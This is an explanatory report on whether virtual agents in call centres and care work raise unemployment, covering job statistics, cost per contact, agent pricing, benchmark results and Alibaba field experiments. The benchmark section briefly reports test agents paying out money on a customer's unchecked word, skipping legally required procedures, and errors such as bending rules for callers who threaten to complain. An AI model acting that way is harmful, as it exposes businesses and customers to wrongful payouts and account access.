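# Do virtual agents in customer service and care raise unemployment?

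## Virtual agents, the jobs they enter and what counts as unemployment

A virtual agent is software that talks with a customer or patient and does tasks that a paid worker would otherwise do. Some agents type, some speak on the telephone, and some appear on a screen with a human face. Companies and hospitals use them to answer questions, change account details and check on people after treatment. Because a company can run many copies of an agent once it has built one, some people worry that agents will take over much of the work in call centres and part of the work in nursing and home care, leaving the people who do this work now unemployed.

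### Four types of digital human

A digital human is a virtual agent with a realistic human face, voice and expressions. The University of Sydney's *Your next colleague might be artificial intelligence* (2023) presents the views of business researchers in Australia and the United States, who sort digital humans by their relationship with the user. Iowa State University's *Are digital humans the employees of the future?* covers the same work and adds examples.

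- A virtual agent, in the researchers' narrower use of the term, serves many people, each with a single task. Selling and staff training are typical uses.
- A virtual assistant helps the same person again and again with a particular kind of task, such as shopping or physical therapy exercises.
- A virtual influencer promotes products to followers and does not tailor anything to them. Miquela, a fictional 19-year-old with 2.8 million Instagram followers, has appeared in advertisements for Prada.
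- A virtual companion keeps someone company for its own sake. The researchers expect the greatest effect in elder care, where a companion could ease loneliness, give reminders about medicines and help people stay longer in their own homes.

Virtual influencers compete with models and marketing staff, and have little to do with service or care work. The other types of virtual agent do some of the same work as call centre workers, therapists and care aides. An agent can do this work without a face, since a voice is enough to take a telephone call, and most of the agents that matter for employment have no face.

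The University of Sydney quotes the researchers as seeing "clear advantages when it comes to cost, customisability, and scalability" in digital humans, but they did not believe that digital humans would replace people in any industry. One of them, Kai Riemer, argued that AI was a long way from responding to the nuances of human communication and might never do so. These views date from February 2023, and conversational AI has improved a lot since then, so the prediction needs checking against newer evidence.

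### Two calls

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests a virtual agent called Riley, which answers the credit-card line of a fictional bank and can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. Riley works out what the caller needs, chooses one of five software tools and gives it the details. The tool runs a command on the bank's database and returns the result, and Riley tells the caller the outcome. On some calls, Riley should refuse the request or send the caller elsewhere. The grader checks the whole record of the call, including the database commands, because an agent can sound fluent and still do the wrong thing to the account.

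An agent's resolution rate, which contact centres also call "containment", is the share of contacts it finishes without a human worker. An escalation is a handover of a contact from the agent to a person. Large companies already divide work this way. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled the chats that qualified for it, though workers could step in, and workers handled the rest from start to finish.

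Dora, a telephone agent from the British company Ufonia, calls patients after cataract surgery to find out whether they need to see a clinician. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a Dutch version at the university eye clinic in Maastricht. Dora confirms the patient's identity and asks about five symptoms: redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). It then takes questions and recommends either no review or a review by a clinician. A classifier sorts each answer into a category such as "red eye" and gives it a confidence score. If the score is too low, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. If information is missing or Dora cannot answer a question, the case goes to a clinician by default.

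One week after surgery, 87 patients had both a call from Dora and an ordinary call from a clinician. Dora cleared 36 of them and flagged 51. The clinicians found a possible concern in just one patient, whom Dora had flagged. A clinic that used Dora as a first filter would therefore have saved 36 calls and still made 51, nearly all of them to people with nothing wrong. The designers had set the thresholds cautiously on purpose. (One true case is also far too few to establish that Dora misses nothing.)

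Britain's National Health Service also keeps a person in the process. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the voice agent Dora recommends a "pass" or "fail", which a clinician then reviews. The English version follows a rule-based script. In an upcoming trial in ten languages at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) will conduct the conversation, but fixed rules will still produce the recommendation.

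### How many people do this work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, the official US profile of the occupation, lists 2,982,900 jobs for 2022. The official count was about 2.8 million for 2024 and 2,666,000 for 2025. These workers handle complaints, process orders and answer questions in nearly every industry, so the figures include many people who have never worked in a call centre.

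Worldwide numbers are estimates from market research firms. Gartner (2022) estimated that there were about 17 million human contact centre agents. Cavell's estimate for 2025 was 15.3 million, according to CX Today's *Bombshell study finds that global contact center agent roles will increase*. The two firms may not count the same people, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Outsourcing firms, which run call centres and do office work for other companies, handle much of the work. In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, including office workers as well as call centre staff, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

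Care has more jobs than customer service. In 2024 the United States had 3,391,000 jobs for registered nurses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, and 4,347,700 for home health and personal care aides, according to the Bureau's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. With customer service, the three occupations total about 10.4 million jobs, or roughly 6 per cent of the 170.3 million US jobs in 2025 given in the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). Customer service alone accounts for about 1.6 per cent.

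### Tasks and jobs

A job is a set of tasks, such as asking patients about pain, that an employer pays one person to do. Dora makes calls that clinicians used to make, but it doesn't take over their other tasks, such as examining eyes and treating complications.

The share of tasks a virtual agent could take over varies greatly between these occupations. Nurses do some of their work by talking, as when they record symptoms, teach patients how to manage an illness and explain what to do at home. They also give medicines, operate equipment and lift people. Aides arrange appointments and help people keep in touch with friends, but they also spend the day bathing and dressing clients, doing laundry and cooking. A virtual agent can't do this physical work. Customer service involves hardly any of it, which is why most of the worry is about call centres.

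Automating some of workers' tasks can still lead to job losses. Suppose 100 workers answer calls all day and a virtual agent takes over work that fills 30 per cent of their time. No job has disappeared, but the employer could now handle the same number of calls with 70 people. It could also keep all 100 and answer more calls, or give some of them different work. Gartner's *Over 50% of Customer Service Organizations Will Double Their Technology Spend* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, 20 per cent said AI had reduced their number of human agents, while nearly 80 per cent of organisations planned to move at least some agents into new roles. The survey does not show how many of those moves will happen.

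### The unemployment rate

Official statistics count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have been looking for it. The labour force is everyone who is employed or unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed share of the labour force. People who have no job and have stopped looking are outside the labour force, so the rate excludes them.

Two flows determine where the rate settles. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs and become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then each month a fraction *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force flows into unemployment and a fraction *fu* flows out. The rate holds steady when the two are equal:

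*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, and therefore *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

If *s* is 1 per cent and *f* is 25 per cent, then *u* is 0.01 / 0.26, or 3.8 per cent. In a labour force of 1,000 people, 38 are unemployed, and every month about ten people lose jobs while about ten others find them. If *f* falls to 20 per cent and *s* stays the same, *u* rises to 0.01 / 0.21, or 4.8 per cent. The average search (1/*f*) has grown from four months to five, so more people are searching at any one time. A rise in *s* from 1 to 1.25 per cent, with *f* still at 25 per cent, would raise *u* by the same amount, because *u* depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*.

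Under the formula, a single wave of dismissals raises unemployment only temporarily. Suppose ten of those 1,000 people lose their jobs to virtual agents in one month, on top of the usual flow, and *s* and *f* then return to normal. Unemployment jumps from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. This increase then shrinks by *s* + *f*, or 26 per cent, each month, so less than a fifth of it remains after half a year. Unemployment stays high only if virtual agents keep job losses above their usual rate or make it harder for unemployed people to find other work.

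If every customer service job in the United States vanished at once and nobody who lost one found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about one and a half percentage points, leaving aside any effect on spending elsewhere. That is a serious rise, about the same as in a mild recession. To cause mass unemployment, agents, or AI more broadly, would have to replace workers well beyond this occupation.

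### Fewer jobs without more unemployment

An occupation can shrink a good deal without raising unemployment. The simplest way is attrition, where employers do not replace some of the people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that customer service would lose 162,700 jobs between 2022 and 2032, a decline of 5 per cent. That is about 16,000 jobs a year in an occupation of almost three million. If just one worker in a hundred retired or changed occupation each year, employers could make the whole reduction without dismissing anyone by leaving a little over half of those jobs unfilled.

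Attrition protects people who already have the jobs more than those who would have been hired into them. A school leaver who would once have started in a call centre has to look for something else. If that takes longer, *f* falls and unemployment rises, even though no one is dismissed.

Workers can also move straight into another job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that call centre headcount worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who move go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. That share covers only people who found another job, so it doesn't show how many found none. Some occupations are growing, and Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that US officials project 847,300 more home health and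 personal care aide jobs by 2035, though former call centre workers may not want to bathe and dress people for a living.

Finally, people can leave the labour force by retiring, going back to study or giving up looking for work. If ten people in the labour force of 1,000 lose their jobs and retire, 38 of the remaining 990 are unemployed, and the rate is still 3.8 per cent. The unemployment rate can be misleading here, because someone who wants a job but has stopped looking has the same effect on it as someone who chose to retire.

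The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the target year of its projections, so they cannot settle whether workers displaced by virtual agents will find jobs. The Bureau also assumes that technology will progress in line with the past, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. The projections are still useful for comparing occupations.

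### The argument as a chain

The worry about virtual agents runs through five claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Agents are cheap to copy, so serving one more customer costs far less than a worker's time.
2. Agents can do the work, including enough of the difficult contacts to make workers unnecessary.
3. Firms therefore need fewer workers, even after lower prices and better service have brought in more customers.
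4. The workers who lose their jobs, or never get them, stay jobless, and the unemployment rate rises and remains high.
5. Unrest follows.

People who disagree about the conclusion often disagree about different claims leading to it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asserted the early claims when he said that customer support would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts that remark with continued growth in the Philippines. Riemer and the other digital-human researchers doubted that agents could do the work. An economist might accept everything Altman says about call centres and still expect low unemployment because the workers will find other jobs.

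The link between unemployment and unrest is weaker than the others. A worker who moves from a call centre to a worse-paid job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed but may still be furious, so unrest could occur without high unemployment. High unemployment could also occur without unrest if people who lose their jobs have savings, benefits or good reason to expect another job soon.

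## How copying an agent lowers the cost of serving a customer

A call centre that has to answer twice as many calls needs roughly twice as many workers, and the new workers cost about as much as the old ones. Large centres need slightly fewer workers per call, because random peaks in demand even out and workers spend less time waiting for a call. Training in the United States usually takes two to four weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and several months for some jobs in finance and insurance. At the median wage of $21.53 an hour, two to four full-time weeks cost between $1,700 and $3,400 in pay. The employer loses that money when a worker leaves. ContactBabel's survey, *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide*, puts average turnover at 30 per cent in 2024. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 workers would have to train about 300 people a year to stay the same size.

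A virtual agent is software, so the company that runs it can create an equally capable copy by loading the same model and instructions onto a second server. The company doesn't have to recruit or train the copy, and pays only for its computing time, plus a telephone line if it takes calls. Most of the expense comes before the company serves its first customer. After that, the marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) is small. The company can also start copies when calls come in and stop them afterwards, whereas the workers in ContactBabel's survey were idle for 12.2 per cent of their paid time.

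### The cost of an average contact

The computing time is only part of what an employer pays, because someone has to set the agent up and workers still have to deal with the contacts it can't finish. Let *F* be the set-up cost, *q* the number of contacts over the life of the system, *m* the agent's marginal cost, *r* the resolution rate and *h* the cost of an escalated contact. Then

cost per contact = *F*/*q* + *m* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

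Every contact, including those the agent fails to resolve, uses some computing and carries a share of the set-up cost. A fraction 1 − *r* of contacts then goes to a worker. An escalated contact usually costs more than an ordinary contact handled by a worker, because the agent has already dealt with the easy cases and the worker has to find out what happened before the handover.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company pays $6 for each contact that a worker handles. A virtual agent would cost $2 million to set up and $0.60 per contact to run. It would resolve 60 per cent of contacts, and each contact it did not resolve would cost $7.

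| Contacts | Set-up | Running the agent | Escalated contacts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $4.00 | $0.60 | $2.80 | $7.40 |
| 1 million | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.80 | $5.40 |
| 10 million | $0.20 | $0.60 | $2.80 | $3.60 |
| 100 million | $0.02 | $0.60 | $2.80 | $3.42 |

The agent breaks even at about 770,000 contacts. With fewer contacts, it is cheaper for the company to keep its workers, even though the agent costs only 60 cents a contact to run. As volume grows past the break-even point, the average cost per contact falls quickly at first and then levels off, because it can't go below $3.40.

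Large employers are therefore likely to automate first, as they did with older technology. In ContactBabel's survey, 10 per cent of small contact centres, 27 per cent of medium ones and 42 per cent of large ones used automated speech recognition, which lets callers speak to a telephone menu. Large centres also have more technical staff, so cost per contact may not fully explain the difference.

Once a company has enough contacts, the resolution rate matters more than the price of computing. At ten million contacts, human work accounts for $2.80 of the example company's $3.60 average cost per contact. Free computing would save 60 cents a contact, while raising the resolution rate from 60 to 70 per cent would save 70 cents. The saving from a higher resolution rate could be smaller, though, because the contacts that remain may be harder. If *h* rose from $7 to $10, the average cost would rise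 to $4.80, and the company would lose half its saving.

Fin, a virtual agent from the software company Intercom, illustrates how a higher resolution rate can lower the cost of each resolution. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom first sold Fin for $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost $1.21. Intercom says Fin's resolution rate later rose from about 35 to about 65 per cent. If the $1.21 estimate assumed the lower rate, and the cost of running a conversation stayed the same, the rise alone would have cut the cost of a resolution to about $0.65, because Intercom also pays for conversations that fail. Intercom's chief AI officer attributed only a couple of percentage points of the rise to better underlying models. Intercom's chief executive says Fin now earns margins typical of software, but the company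 has never published its cost per resolution.

### What a human contact costs

An inbound call in the United States costs $7.20 on average, according to a survey of 207 organisations in ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026). That is 47 per cent more than an email (about $4.90) and 23 per cent more than a web chat (about $5.85).

Most of the $7.20 is wages. The average service call in 2024 lasted about seven minutes (423 seconds). Workers spent half their time talking and the rest on notes, paperwork, email, training and waiting, so each call takes up about 14 minutes of paid time, which costs about $5 at the median wage. Benefits, supervisors, premises and software make up the rest. Firms in business support services, the industry that includes call-centre contractors, pay a median of only $17.68 an hour.

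Other estimates are higher. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median of $13.50 for a contact with a worker and $1.84 for self-service. Gartner's figures probably differ from ContactBabel's because the two cover different mixes of companies and include different overheads. Intercom's chief executive has put the full cost of a human resolution at $26. That figure isn't directly comparable, because one resolution can take several contacts, and Intercom has a reason to choose a high figure because it sells an alternative to human workers.

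Pay is far lower offshore. Fortune (2026) gives a range of about $243 to $1,948 a month for call centre workers in the Philippines, against an American average of about $2,866. The bottom of the Philippine range is below the country's average full-time wage of 21,544 pesos a month, or about $350 at the same exchange rate. BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025) takes that average from an official survey of all kinds of formal work.

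The relevant cost to a company buying the service is the rate it pays the outsourcing firm, which covers supervision and other overheads as well as wages. *Call Center Outsourcing Cost Comparison for 2027* (Grigalashvili, 2026), written for an outsourcing firm, quotes an industry index with rates of $8 to $15 an hour in the Philippines and $28 to $42 in the United States. If a call takes 14 minutes of paid time in both places, it costs roughly $2 to $3.50 in the Philippines and $6.50 to $10 in the United States. A virtual agent therefore has to be much cheaper to compete with workers in the Philippines than with workers in the United States.

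### What agents cost now

Several large sellers now charge per resolution. The prices below come from Intercom's price list, Tutova's *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its* (2026), Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, and Rike and Buchanan.

| Agent | Price | What triggers the charge |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot Customer Agent | $0.50 | A resolved conversation |
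| Fin | $0.99 | An "outcome", which includes some handovers to workers |
| Zendesk Unlimited | From $0.99 | An issue resolved by AI, a worker or both |
| Zendesk, older plans | $1.50 to $2 | A resolution by AI that passes an automated check |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | A resolution without a worker |

The buyer pays a price per resolution only on the contacts the agent resolves, so that price differs from *m*. At a 60 per cent resolution rate, Fin's $0.99 comes to about $0.59 per contact, close to the figure in the example, and Salesforce's $2 comes to $1.20.

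The real cost also depends on how a resolution is defined. Intercom counts a Fin conversation as a success if the customer sends nothing more for 24 hours, though it cancels the charge if the customer returns. Zendesk waits 72 hours. Some customers who stop replying have their answer, but others have given up and will phone later. Suppose the company in the example pays $1 each for 60 resolutions in every 100 contacts, but ten of those customers phone back and speak to a worker. Its true resolution rate is 50 per cent, and at ten million contacts its average cost per contact is $4.30 instead of $3.60.

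Companies usually pay for voice agents by the minute. OpenAI bills its GPT-Live voice service by the second, including silences, and charges separately for the model that reasons and uses tools behind the voice. *OpenAI Realtime API pricing*, by the software developer Fora Soft, lists a voice rate of $0.05 a minute, or about 35 cents for a seven-minute call. A ready-made platform adds another $0.05 to $0.08 a minute, bringing the call to between 70 and 90 cents, not counting the reasoning model. In *Realtime API pricing questions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer who used an older OpenAI model reported a bill of about 20 cents a minute, or $1.40 for the same call. All of these prices are well below that of a call handled by an American worker, and most are below that of a call handled by a worker in the Philippines.

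Large companies have an advantage here too. Fora Soft estimates that a company should build its own voice agent once it handles more than about 150,000 minutes of calls a month, or around 21,000 calls of average length. Fora Soft is paid to build such agents, so the true threshold may be higher.

A digital human costs more to run than a voice alone, because a computer has to draw a moving face in time with the speech for every conversation. The University of Sydney researchers gave no price for the face. They thought a plain text chatbot was better for quick exchanges, and a face helped most with complex instructions, emotional engagement and customers who were unsure what they wanted. If the face added 20 cents to each contact and an escalation cost $7, then by the formula it would have to raise the resolution rate by about three percentage points to pay for itself, which seems unlikely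 when a customer is asking for an account balance.

Sellers also publish estimates of the total saving. *AI Customer Service Cost Savings*, from Fin (formerly Intercom), claims a net reduction of 20 to 35 per cent in the first year. This is plausible for a fairly large company, since the example above gives savings of 10 per cent at one million contacts and 40 per cent at ten million. But Fin profits if people believe the claim, and a small company could easily lose money on the same agent.

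### Whether prices will stay low

Gartner (2026) predicts that resolving a customer service issue with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects this because data centres will cost more, sellers will need to make a profit and harder tasks will use more computing. In *AI's Broken Promise* (Fisher, 2026), Gartner's Patrick Quinlan argues that today's prices are artificially low, and Fisher cites estimates that AI companies subsidise their models by up to 90 per cent.

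If the subsidy is 90 per cent, the full price of the model is ten times what buyers pay now. The cost of running an agent would rise by less, because the model is only part of that cost. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20 to 25 per cent of the variable cost of running AI agents. If that holds in customer service, a tenfold rise in token prices would raise the cost of a $1 resolution to between $2.80 and $3.25. Costs could therefore reach Gartner's figure this way, but only if the most extreme estimate of the subsidy is right and efficiency does not improve.

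Prices instead fell during 2026. HubSpot cut its price from $1 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April, and Zendesk's new plan starts below its old one. Sellers can cut prices while losing money, so these cuts don't refute Gartner. A better reason for doubt is that companies can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a model that summarised conversations. It switched to an open-weight model that it had trained for the task and saved nearly all of the money.

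A price of $3 would matter most offshore. The next table uses the same invented agent at ten million contacts. It assumes that an ordinary offshore contact costs $3 and an escalated one costs $3.50.

| | Worker only | Agent at $1 per resolution | Agent at $3 per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.00 | $3.60 | $4.80 |
| Offshore | $3.00 | $2.20 | $3.40 |

At $1, the agent saves $2.40 a contact in the United States and 80 cents offshore. At $3, it still saves money in the United States but loses money offshore. On cost alone, American jobs are more exposed than Philippine ones. But offshore workers often handle simpler requests, and the gap would narrow if the agent resolved more of those requests. As the trade publication CMSWire points out, the forecast mainly concerns contacts that AI handles alone, and an agent that just helps a worker finish sooner could still pay for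 itself.

### What copying does not make free

Before an agent that works at one bank can work at another, someone has to connect it to the second bank's records, write down the bank's rules and decide which transactions the agent may carry out. Each new company therefore pays its own *F*, though it can then copy its agent as often as it likes. Salesforce concedes that building an agent on its earlier software "was real work", and calls messy data the biggest reason agents fail. It says its new Help Agent takes only minutes to set up. That agent can answer questions and manage cases immediately, but the buyer still has to add actions such as managing orders.

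Cheaper set-up would lead smaller employers to use virtual agents. If *F* in the example fell from $2 million to $100,000, the break-even point would drop from 770,000 contacts to about 38,000. Even if a seller charges no set-up fee, *F* isn't zero, because the buyer's own staff have to prepare the data. Quinlan adds that the specialists who run these systems earn much more than call centre workers, and that many companies use more computing than they expected.

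Checking the agent's work adds to the cost. Zendesk uses a second AI model to confirm that a customer's problem has been solved, which costs money each time it runs. The cost also depends on the software that decides what the agent does next and how often it calls the model. Nexithon Technologies cites an experiment in which changing only this software cut the cost of a task from $0.21 to $0.12. It also reports that the cost of the same task can vary thirtyfold between runs, though this was for agents that write code or do research, whose tasks are much longer than answering a customer's question.

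When a company copies an agent, it also copies the agent's mistakes. If the agent misapplies the refund policy, it does so on every call until someone notices, whereas a worker's misunderstanding affects only that worker's calls. Suppose an agent wrongly pays out $50 in one of every 200 contacts. That adds 25 cents to the average cost of a contact, or $2.5 million over ten million contacts. Workers make mistakes too, so only the difference between the agent's error costs and theirs counts against the agent. Engineers can also correct every copy at once. But a company will reasonably want a person to approve large payments, which lowers the agent's resolution rate.

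Computing capacity is also limited. An extra visitor to an ordinary website costs almost nothing, but an AI model has to compute every reply afresh. Quinlan says that serving more users takes an almost proportional increase in computing, which means more chips, electricity and cooling. A company can normally rent the extra capacity within minutes, far quicker than hiring people, but the rent will go up if everyone wants the same chips.

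Some customers will insist on a person. In a Zendesk survey, 84 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the option of speaking to one. Gartner expects that rules on the right to speak to a person will increase the number of contacts workers handle by 30 per cent by 2028. In the example, workers would then handle 52 of every hundred contacts instead of 40, and the average cost would rise from $3.60 to $4.44. Using the agent would still be cheaper than using workers alone, but the company would need many more workers than its engineers had planned for.

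Finally, copying an agent doesn't add capacity for physical work. Ufonia could run thousands of copies of Dora at once, but someone would still have to be in the room to examine a cataract patient's eye. Giving an agent a robot body would bring back much of the cost that copying removes, because every robot needs its own motors, battery and repairs. Home care employers would still have to pay someone to do the physical work, even if the virtual agent were free.

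## How much of a service worker's job agents can do

The resolution rate largely determines how much a company saves. It depends on what customers ask for and on how many steps of the job the agent gets right, because a single wrong step can spoil a contact that had gone well.

### From the request to the handover

Suppose a bank customer has lost a wallet and asks a virtual agent to freeze the card inside. The agent has to understand the request, look up the bank's rules and the customer's records, check whether the rules allow the request, change the account, and pass the customer to a worker if it can't finish. In this case, the rules and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel the card instead, so freezing it as the customer asked would be a mistake.

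*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a fictional bank with 698 documents of product details and internal procedures. An average task requires about 19 of these documents and nine or ten commands to the bank's software. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if it leaves the bank's database in the right state. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5 per cent of the tasks.

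Some failures began when agents misread the request. One customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed that this meant credit cards, although the bank paid referral bonuses on other accounts too. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches accounted for about 23 per cent of failures. A telephone agent also has to cope with accents, background noise and interruptions, which *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes in its test of spoken calls.

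Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25 per cent of the tasks when it had to search for the right documents and 40 per cent when the researchers gave it exactly the ones it needed. Even with the right documents, it had to apply rules that depended on one another. For example, the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a customer has a dispute open. When a customer wanted both a dispute and a higher limit, many agents handled the requests in the order they came. Other agents believed a customer who said that the bank had approved all the disputes, and paid out the money without checking.

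Mistakes do more harm once the agent can change an account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists errors to check for in customer service, such as refunding more than the customer paid, cancelling something nobody asked to cancel, giving account access to a caller who provides only a name, and bending the rules for someone who threatens to complain. Wrong information can also be expensive. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, according to *Automating Call Centers with AI* in Communications of the ACM.

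An agent can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. Under a US regulation, for example, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by telephone must say so during the call and give the customer an address to send it to. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services. The models reached the right result in 69 per cent of runs, but did so while following every required procedure in only 14 per cent. In banking, the figures were 94 and 6 per cent.

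The 14 per cent figure probably understates how well agents in general perform. One missed requirement fails the whole run, and an AI judge that does much of the grading agreed with a human expert in only 88 per cent of the conversations used to develop it. The test included none of the leading models of autumn 2026. Human workers forget disclosures too, and without a human score it is hard to tell how much worse the agents are. Still, a bank that checked only whether its agent had filed the dispute would miss most of the agents' failures.

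### Test scores in late 2026

The best-known test of service agents is τ-bench, which covers airline bookings, online shopping and mobile phone faults. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated it into Japanese and found two flaws in the original. About 10 per cent of the airline and shopping tasks had no fair solution. The scoring also left out attempts in which a model kept giving empty replies, so one small model scored 93 per cent on the airline tasks instead of 29. This scoring error made little difference to the strongest models' results.

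For the banking tasks, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists newer results from an independent testing company. Sierra's *τ-voice* follows the progress of voice agents on spoken versions of the τ-bench tasks. (Sierra sells virtual agents and also develops these tests.)

| Task | Best score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone faults, in Japanese | 99.4% | Claude Fable 5 | Yano and colleagues |
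| Airline bookings, in Japanese | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 | Yano and colleagues |
| Online shopping, in Japanese | 85.1% | Qwen3.5-397B | Yano and colleagues |
| Spoken calls, April 2026 | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Sierra |
| Bank support | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |
| Regulated services, result and procedure | 21.7% | GLM-5.1 | Yu and colleagues |

Agents do best when they start with a clear policy and a full set of tools. The banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find both in the bank's documents. Even so, the best score on these tasks doubled between March and December 2026. Voice agents' scores rose even faster, from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, when the best text agents scored about 85 per cent.

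Agents sometimes fail tests because the simulated customer makes a mistake or the test itself is flawed. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts at the Japanese shopping tasks. An AI judge attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the test. By that count, the agent made a decisive mistake in about 7 per cent of attempts. But simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones in some ways, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for people.

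An agent's ability also varies more from task to task than an average score shows. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 passed 25 per cent of the banking tasks on a single attempt and 13 per cent on all four of four attempts. If it had had a 25 per cent chance of passing every task, it would have passed fewer than one task in 200 on all four attempts. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very poor at others. This unevenness helps employers, who can send the agent only the requests it handles well and leave the rest to workers.

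### Resolution rates with real customers

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent on customer service chats on Taobao, with workers supervising. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that only 5.8 per cent of the chats in the experiment were standard enough for the agent. It took on 11,069 of these and finished 35 per cent of them without help. At those rates, an agent would resolve about 2 per cent of all chats on its own.

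Intercom's figure for its agent Fin is about 65 per cent. Several differences likely explain why the Taobao figure is lower. A simpler chatbot handled Taobao's easy questions first, so the chats in the experiment were harder than the full mix a company receives. The agent in the experiment also ran on models that are now more than two years old. And Intercom's count includes some customers who just stopped replying. The Taobao figure is best read as a low starting point, and Intercom's as what a seller achieves with customers whose requests suit its product.

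The experiment's most useful results are about escalation. The next table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that workers handled alone. Customers gave ratings from one to five.

| How the agent's chat went | Share | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
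| A worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | 6.0 points more | 0.93 lower |

Chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long as those handled by a worker. (The published figure is 64.6 per cent less time, but that is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a 48 per cent reduction.) Chats that were escalated to a worker took longer than if a worker had handled them from the start.

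The last row probably makes the agent look worse than it was. The researchers sorted its chats by how they turned out, but their matching could not identify which of the workers' customers were about to get upset. Some customers who became upset with the agent would have been upset with a worker too. Comparing all the eligible chats avoids this problem, because Alibaba chose at random which workers would have the agent. In that comparison, the agent lowered ratings by 0.41 points and did not clearly change how many customers came back with the same issue.

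Workers do not resolve every issue either, so an agent does not have to be perfect to match them. People handled nearly all the chats in the experiment, and 43 per cent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

### Tools that advise a worker

Many companies use AI to help workers answer customers. The AI suggests a reply or a solution, and the worker decides whether to use it. Two large studies measured how much this helps.

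*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 technical support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different people at different times, so workers who had it could be compared with those still waiting for it. Those with access resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained the most, and the most experienced gained little, probably because the assistant passed on habits that the best workers already had.

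*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba in early 2024, separate from the one with the autonomous agent. It covered 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks. About half the workers received a tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send the draft, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about 22 per cent of chats.

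The average effects of access to the tool were small. Workers identified the customer's issue 8.2 per cent faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1 per cent shorter, or about six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.04 points. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days did not change, which makes sense because the tool gave workers no new powers to solve problems.

The averages conceal large differences between workers. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by their earlier customer ratings:

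- Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest fifth, 0.19 for the second and 0.08 for the third.
- The fourth fifth saw no clear change.
- Ratings fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same issue.

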